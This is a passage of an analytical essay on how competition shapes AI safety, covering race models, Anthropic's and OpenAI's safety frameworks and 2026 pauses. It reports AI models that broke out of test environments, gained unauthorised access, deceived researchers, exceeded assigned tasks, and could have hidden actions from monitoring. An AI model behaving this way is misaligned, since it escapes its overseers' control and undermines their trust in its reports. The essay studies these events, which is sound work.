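The table assumes that the safer design starts with half the places. A 10 percent disadvantage barely matters when there are six places, and luck largely decides the outcome, but with a hundred places the same disadvantage almost always eliminates the safer design.

The value of a head start also depends on the number of places in the market. A safer design that starts with four places out of six has a 59 percent chance of taking them all, despite its lower fitness. In a market with a hundred places, the same design has only a 35 percent chance, even if it starts with ninety. Hendrycks's claim that careful developers lose regardless of who starts ahead is therefore much more plausible for a large market than for a small one.

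Selection also takes time. In the six-place market, one design typically takes over after about twenty replacements, but with a hundred places it takes several thousand. At one replacement a month, that would take centuries. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become extremely short, perhaps minutes, in which case selection could work much faster.

It is unclear how many places to count in the case of AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which suggests that luck plays a large role. But thousands of businesses decide how much freedom to give their AI agents, and each decision could count as a place. Luck might then determine which developers' models survive, while selection determines how much freedom businesses give them.

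These figures are only illustrative, because the fitness of 0.9 is an assumption and real companies do not replace each other at random. An early majority becomes harder to overturn if companies copy whatever is most common, as they might with an industry standard, while selection becomes stronger if they copy only their most profitable competitors. New entrants prevent any outcome from being permanent. If they occasionally bring in one design or the other with equal probability, the safer design holds all the places in the six-place market about 37 percent of the time, and the less safe design holds them all for most of the rest. With a hundred places, the safer design holds the whole market only about 0.003 percent of the time.

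### Racing to be first

Safety can also decline without any careful company failing, because careful companies may become less careful to keep up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams try to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

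A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams. With $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and with $e=1$ it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in those cases the chance of a disaster is now higher by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss are equal when

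$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

This is the equilibrium, the point at which no team benefits from changing its own safety level. If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams choose complete safety. If there are two teams and $e$ and $\mu$ both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. The next table gives the chance of a disaster for other cases with $\mu=1$, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

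| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. Knowledge of capabilities can also make a disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are evenly matched have a reason to undercut each other on safety. But adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capabilities and these vary widely, because a large field will probably contain a strong team that can win without taking risks. With $\mu=5$ and enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

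When nobody knows any capabilities, every team is equally likely to win and all of them choose the same level of safety, so chance determines which team wins but doesn't affect the danger. When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a leader ahead by only 0.1 chooses 0.1. In this case, a lucky early lead could make the outcome safer if it was large.

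Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a similar race between states to deploy a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. Information about competitors can increase or reduce the danger. States compete less when they learn that there is a wide gap between them, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn that they are closely matched.

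These models fit a race for one decisive prize better than they fit today's market, where different companies often take the technical lead. A company that can soon catch up has less reason to take extreme risks now. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precautions matter, although several developers may deploy dangerous systems at once.

### Races with more than one outcome

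In some race models, competition can lead to either caution or recklessness, depending on what developers do at the start. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies advance one step per round if they take precautions and one and a half steps if they don't. The race ends at random after at least five rounds, and the leading company wins a prize. A company that skipped precautions may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned.

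*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the average earnings in this kind of race for companies that are always careful and for companies that are always careless but avoid the setback.

| | Against a careful company | Against a careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company earns | 59 | 5.4 |
| Careless company earns | 121.6 | 68 |

Let $p$ be the chance that an always careless company suffers the setback. Against a careful opponent, a careless company earns $121.6(1-p)$ on average, which is less than the 59 a careful company would earn once $p$ exceeds about 52 percent. Against a careless opponent, it earns $68(1-p)$ on average, which is less than the 5.4 a careful company would earn only once $p$ exceeds 92 percent. Between these two values of $p$, a company does best to copy its opponent.

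Suppose $p$, a company's risk of ruining itself, is 70 percent and companies in a large population meet at random. Being careful is then the better choice only if more than 40 percent of the others are careful. A population in which 45 percent start out careful would tend towards universal care, while one that starts at 35 percent would tend towards universal carelessness. Because each company's best choice depends on what others have chosen, a few early decisions could establish a lasting norm. But this happens only when $p$ is high. If the harm falls mostly on outsiders, $p$ may be small even though the danger is great, and all companies end up careless, whatever the starting point.

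*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern when two firms can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far their AI capabilities are ahead of safety. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and "pacing" can be stable. Under pacing, a firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader advances a certain distance beyond what is safe and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater, or the firms are more patient. But even very fast progress in safety does not rule out racing, so better safety research alone might not end a race that had already begun.

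Firms also need to know what their competitors are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they can't reliably tell whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give way. Inspections could therefore help even if every firm already wanted to slow down.

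### When safety pays

Competition has sometimes made a dangerous technology safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete partly on their safety records and regulators set standards. Passengers have a reason to care about safety because their own lives are at risk. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures and led to costly legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

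Nuclear power also became safer, but largely because of strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think the rules became excessive and held back the industry. Regulation can put an industry's firms on an equal footing and still make the industry less able to compete with alternatives.

AI developers face less of this pressure when the victims are not their customers, or when nobody can tell which system caused the harm. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, because it has far more uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, while an AI regulator has to consider harms as different as biological weapons and voter manipulation.

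*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a simple race model in which detection can remove the advantage of skipping precautions. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing in that round. If skipping precautions makes a team 50 percent faster, it gets 60 percent of the market against one careful competitor, instead of half. A one in six chance of being found out cancels this gain. The chance would have to be higher to also offset what the team saves by skipping precautions and any prize for finishing first.

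Legal liability can also make precautions worthwhile, if the developer has enough money to pay for the harm. Suppose skipping a precaution saves $10 million a year but creates a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that does $4 billion of damage. If courts hold the developer responsible half the time, its expected penalty is $20 million a year, so it should take the precaution. But if the developer has only $1 billion to lose, the expected penalty falls to $5 million, which is less than it saves by skipping the precaution. Compulsory insurance for the full damage would restore the incentive if insurers charged careful developers less, but that may be difficult when accidents are so rare.

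Penalties change the outcome far more in a large market than in a small one. In the Moran example, if a penalty reduces the less safe design's fitness by 15 percent, the safer design becomes about 6 percent fitter than its competitor instead of 10 percent less fit. With a hundred places, its chance of filling them all rises from 0.5 percent to about 95 percent. With six places, it rises only from 42 percent to 54 percent. A government that wanted a particular safeguard to survive among a handful of leading developers would therefore do better to require it of all of them than to make it slightly more profitable.

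## What has happened to safety commitments under competition

### The case for a safety-minded leader

Some people who fear advanced AI have concluded that they should help build it. If the leading developers shape what the rest of the industry does, careful people may do more good at one of them than elsewhere. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, has argued this since its early years. In a 2023 essay on AI safety, it argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. Anthropic (2026) also describes hoping for a "race to the top", in which one company's strict safeguards encourage competitors to adopt similar ones. It expected evidence from its own models to help persuade governments too.

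Critics object that every new developer speeds up the race. A safety-minded company still buys chips, hires researchers and releases models that its competitors then try to beat. To use invented numbers, suppose its example cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 9, but the added competition shortens everyone's preparations enough to raise that risk by a fifth. The risk would then be 10.8 percent, higher than without the company. Nobody has measured either effect, and one more entrant may add little speed when several rich companies are already racing. Anthropic took the objection seriously enough to withhold its first Claude in 2022, but it now competes for the technical lead.

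The argument that safety depends on careful people staying at the front can also be used to excuse almost anything, because any precaution that might make them fall behind starts to look dangerous. A company that relies on this argument therefore needs a limit it will keep even if it falls behind, and Anthropic had one in writing until February 2026.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy made conditional promises. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

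Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that pledge with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and a list of measures the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

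An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay a model for safety reasons. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
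| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Race models predict the most recklessness in that situation, which may well be the usual one, since technical leads have recently been short. The promise in the second row could also easily fail to apply, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all five would provide it is only 33 percent.

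Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for the change, but acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It rewrote its pledge because of what it expected competitors to do. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, as they can when buyers choose a technology. If each developer prepares for the others to abandon their precautions, none will offer a firm promise that the others can rely on.

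Anthropic also gives reasons that have little to do with competitors. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. One company may be unable to provide some of the planned safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which says that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

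Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The old pledge was therefore weaker than many people thought, but it still had some force because a company that abandons a public promise has to explain itself. Under the new wording, Anthropic would not have to explain itself in the situation where it would be most tempted to go ahead.

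The rewrite also added some obligations. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. An April revision gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Another April revision states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Outsiders can therefore now learn more about a dangerous decision, although the company has promised less about what it will decide. The version adopted in July 2026 kept the appendix on competitors.

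Competition explains the loss of the pledge better than chance does, since Anthropic planned the change and gave its reasons. The lack of a law binding all developers also mattered, because a company has much less to fear from pausing if its competitors have to meet the same standard.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax some of its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Otherwise, the framework requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology or cybersecurity. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, it also requires them during development.

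OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk AI system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has released such a system. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to changes among leading developers. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

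A sensible argument for the clause is that when anyone can get dangerous instructions from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals inconvenience its legitimate users and protect very few people. Several companies can reason this way at once, though. Suppose a competitor's model already effectively helps 90 of every 100 people trying to build a weapon, and dropping OpenAI's safeguards would help 2 more. OpenAI might fairly call the increase small. But if five developers make the same judgement and each helps a different 2 people, the total rises from 90 to 100.

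The requirement that OpenAI keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's sets a low minimum when the competitor is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the competitor's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the requirement. It would have to rely on its own judgement of the overall risk to avoid dropping that far.

The 2025 revision also removed persuasion, including political manipulation, from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, that much of the problem needed a society-wide response, and that it would continue to prohibit political manipulation through other rules. Competition may have influenced this decision, but the framework contains no evidence that it did.

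In its published accounts of its decisions in 2026, OpenAI describes stronger safeguards and does not invoke the clause. The clause is therefore evidence of how OpenAI expected competition to affect it, not evidence that it has already given up safeguards.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. The incident was unplanned, and it led several companies to change how they trained and tested models. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of such concerns.

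Much of what OpenAI halted was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. Developers use it to teach models to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and may give them access to software tools during training.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
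| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, after a model gained limited internet access | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, expected in October | OpenAI still described the model as held back on 18 November |

None of these measures stopped the company's work altogether. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, two days after formally placing it at the Critical level.

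The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. The model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

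These faults appeared weeks after OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that came closest to behaving as intended. Even within one company's series of models, good behaviour does not reliably carry over from one model to the next.

Commercial interest could explain part of the decision. A business won't want to leave an agent unsupervised if it ignores instructions, so OpenAI had a reason to withhold the model even if the company cared only about sales. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that obeyed its customers perfectly but helped them harm strangers.

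### What the restraint cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stronger security caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research, but it gives no total in money. It estimates that the automated systems now monitoring models for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to escape use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer can therefore do about 17 percent less of that work than it could without monitoring. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to improve its models or serve more customers.

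OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the new safeguards might also slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that the pause had some safety benefit. The company built imitation targets to see whether a model given a very hard hacking exercise would attack the surrounding systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of research, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the pause.

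Competitors had little time to benefit from the pauses. The two-week pause was less than a third of the typical seven-week technical lead, and the 11-day pause less than a quarter. OpenAI also launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in late September. Business customers seldom switch suppliers, so a developer probably loses few of them through a short delay, though it may lose more first-time buyers. The absence of GPT-6.1 Astra could do OpenAI more commercial harm, because it has lasted longer and the model was meant to be good at the long, unsupervised jobs that businesses want done.

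To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare the choices new customers made during the delays with those made just before, and allow for the models that competitors released in the meantime. Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't show whether the delays had an effect, because it began long before OpenAI paused anything.

### Why OpenAI paused

No law forced OpenAI to slow down, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government of Astra's delay voluntarily. Chance affected the timing, because a test that went wrong in July led OpenAI to do security work sooner than it might have otherwise. OpenAI might have held Astra back anyway, since Astra was not involved in the July breach and its hacking ability was a separate reason for concern.

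OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to similar problems. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though Anthropic had mistakenly given them internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it had taken the narrower step of pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halting outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. It is unclear how much this set Anthropic back.

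OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and competing for many of the same customers, so competition alone does not explain the difference between them. OpenAI's breach was more serious, which explains some of it, and the rest probably reflects the judgement of the people in charge. Their reputations would have suggested the opposite, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

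OpenAI also had to consider its staff. Several senior people responsible for safety or ethics had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition for researchers can make a company more cautious even while competition for customers makes it less so. This effect lasts only while safety-minded researchers are valuable to their employers and have somewhere better to go.

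In November, after both pauses had ended, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These include training its most capable models without live internet access and passing a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. The effects of the July breach therefore outlasted the emergency, although OpenAI can still change these rules at any time.

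### Proposals to slow down together

A company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage without knowing whether anyone will follow. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

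Evaluators are the easiest part for a company to adopt alone because using them need not delay anything. Agreeing on a common speed is much harder. Companies that agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, which exists partly to prevent such agreements, so they might need a government's permission.

The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to keep by showing each company whether the others had stopped. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, tried this kind of inspection at OpenAI earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production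 safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. To confirm that a company was keeping to an agreement, inspectors would need continuing access and permission to report their findings.

In OpenAI's own tests, teams of agents instructed to attack its research systems also escaped their closed environments and reached the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed these security flaws before it resumed training. An outsider who had read only the company's written security rules could not have known about them.

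Even without an agreement, companies may pause for longer if they know others are doing the same. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. But someone has to judge what is reasonable, and a company in a close race benefits from a lenient standard.

### How written frameworks spread

Safety frameworks have spread from a few developers to many. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* appeared in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies from several countries agreed to publish such frameworks.

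Anthropic counts this as a success for its race to the top. The order of events is consistent with that claim but does not prove it. Leading developers had another reason to publish safety policies, because the British government had asked them to do so before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI may also have begun its framework before it saw Anthropic's, since three months is a short time to develop one. Anthropic probably influenced the form these documents took, but companies might have written something similar without it.

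Specific safeguards have spread too. In May 2025 Anthropic began using automated filters to block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. These filters are better evidence than the frameworks that competition can leave room for safety, because a filter changes what a customer can do. But Anthropic also reports that its filters and related protections came at a reasonable cost, so the case does not show that an expensive safeguard would also spread.

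Companies may also come to describe good behaviour in similar ways. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares this with Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude. OpenAI may have borrowed the approach, or both companies may have found that narrow rules work badly in situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully follow the new document, so a principle can spread between companies well before their models act on it.

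### The parts that became law

Governments have begun to require safety frameworks, which developers had previously published voluntarily. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks. In the European Union, a code of practice describes how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the AI Act.

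Anthropic's original pledge to pause did not become a general legal duty. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safeguards and sets no level of danger at which training must stop. The European code goes further, because its signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. But they largely define what is acceptable themselves, and Meta declined to sign.

The penalties differ far more than the documents do. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic would take in that much in about eight minutes at the annual revenue rate of $65 billion reported in July. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or nearly $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate. A fine of that size could outweigh the savings from skipping a precaution if regulators detect the violation.

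Making promises enforceable can also discourage companies from promising much. Both leading developers now keep separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet the Californian and European rules. It leaves safety practices that go beyond the law to OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. This separation may simply keep legal definitions apart from a company's own, but it may also give regulators little power over the more ambitious promises, which competition is most likely to weaken.

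Leadership and law together explain the spread of safety frameworks better than competition does. A few companies wrote the first ones, and governments then required most others to have them. Competition may still have influenced which parts survived. Publishing a framework is easy for a developer, while pausing could lose it the lead, and far more companies now have to publish than to pause.

### When usage limits cost customers

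A supplier can also lose business by restricting what its customers do with a model. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, and Amodei later said such restrictions had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Those customers could turn to other suppliers, including Chinese developers of open models, so the decision may have affected their choice of supplier more than what they could do with AI.

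In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. They later disagreed over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

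OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which would mean the limits survived the change of supplier. Critics thought the wording relied too heavily on existing law and left the government more freedom than Anthropic's terms had. If they were right, a customer with enough bargaining power got looser limits by changing supplier.

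Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, the lost contract would have been only about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue rate reported that July. The supply-chain label was a bigger threat, because companies that work for the Pentagon might also have to stop using Claude. Some consumers sided with Anthropic, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, though many people who download an app out of sympathy may not pay for it later.

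Anthropic's leaders chose to keep the company's limits on how its AI could be used, and the government used its power as a buyer to punish them. Competition mattered mainly because the Pentagon had another capable supplier. Anthropic easily survived losing the Pentagon's business because most of its customers were private businesses that didn't need the uses it had refused. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts could have gone bankrupt after making the same decision.

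Limits on hacking tools raise a similar problem with ordinary customers. OpenAI initially offered Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Until then, a security company outside the group had to wait or use another developer's model. Such a company can have a legitimate reason to leave, and OpenAI may find it hard to tell how many left because of the restriction.

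## Would the same kinds of AI prevail if history were rerun?

OpenAI paused its training after an unplanned breach, and Anthropic lost a government customer because its leaders kept limits in place. Both companies might have acted differently under other leaders or in a less eventful summer. It is harder to say whether this would change the kinds of AI that most people end up using.

Contingency is the degree to which a different early event would have led to a different outcome. The more strongly separate lines of development converge, the lower the contingency. One way to put a number on both is to imagine many reruns of history and ask how often two of them would agree. If outcome $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of reruns, the chance that two reruns agree is

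$$A = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The answer depends on whether one compares the leading firm, the winning architecture or the systems' behavior. If one firm led in 40 percent of reruns and six others led in 10 percent each, two reruns would have the same leader only 22 percent of the time. If the transformer won in 90 percent of reruns and a single rival won in the rest, two reruns would have the same winning architecture 82 percent of the time. Behavior has to be compared one trait at a time, since assistants might be polite in every rerun but differ in whether they help with hacking.

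These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why answering one question doesn't answer the others. Different firms could train the same architecture to behave the same way, or one firm could lead in every rerun but use different safeguards each time.

### A market with eight histories

Nobody can rerun the AI industry, but the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) reran a small music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants chose which of 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rated the ones they heard and could then download them.

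Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so the worlds were in effect eight histories of the same market. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the first group, where nobody could see what others had chosen.

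To measure inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient. For $S$ songs whose market shares $m_i$ add up to 1, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\lvert m_i - m_j\rvert.$$

It is zero when all songs do equally well and approaches 1 when one song has nearly the whole market. Four songs with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market would score 0.25.

The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average gap between its market shares in different worlds. A song with 10 percent in one world, 3 percent in another and 2 percent in a third has gaps of 7, 8 and 1 percentage points, an average of about 5.3. They then averaged these results over all the songs. To see how large the gaps would be if visitors chose independently, they randomly split the group that saw no download counts in half 1,000 times.

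The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, all visitors saw the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, the songs' success was more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the group without counts, and it was less predictable. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Seeing other people's choices therefore made the hits bigger and harder to predict.

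The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share.

If AI models were like these songs, a clearly bad model would be unlikely to win, but which of several good ones won could easily depend on luck. But a song stays the same however many people download it, while an AI firm can spend its income on a better model, which would make early luck more valuable. Visitors also came only once and paid nothing, whereas a business can drop a model that keeps failing. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it.

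All eight worlds also had the same 48 songs, so the experiment reran only people's choices among finished products. It is evidence about which firm might lead, but not about which architectures engineers would have invented.

### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how groups of AI models settle on an arbitrary convention. They usually took 24 copies of one language model and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five turns, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single letter by round 15.

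The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won much more often than others. Sometimes this was because individual copies favored a letter from the start. When the list was the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A, and groups always settled on it.

Favourites also emerged when the copies had no initial preference. Given only Q and M to choose from, Meta's Llama 3.1 first chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By the third turn it chose M about 56 percent of the time, averaged over the most likely histories. The bias came from how it responded to failure. A copy that had played M and then Q without a match went back to M in 85 percent of cases, while a copy that had played Q and then M without a match went back to Q in only 45 percent. Once M was slightly ahead, more pairs matched on it, which made it even more popular.

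M was no better than Q, since both earned the same points, but an observer who saw M win rerun after rerun might conclude that it had some advantage. AI developers with similar habits could likewise arrive at the same poor safeguard in every rerun, so convergence doesn't prove that a design is good.

The researchers also tested how firmly a group held to its letter by adding agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Two conventions that look equally settled can therefore differ in how easy they are to change.

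Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised a well-known game from their training text and reproduced its usual ending. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models, when asked, described playing against one partner. The models also recommended sticking with the first letter that worked, which would have left different pairs on different letters. The reply's best argument is that a memorised ending can't easily explain how a minority overturned a settled convention. But Flint Ashery and colleagues grant that it is difficult to test conclusively how far a prompt overrides what a model has already learned.

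The experiment resembles the AI industry only where most of the benefit comes from making the same choice as other people, as with a common format for requests. Its agents had no costs or customers, and none could go bankrupt. They also lost points for being different, whereas firms can profit from it.

### Discoveries made twice

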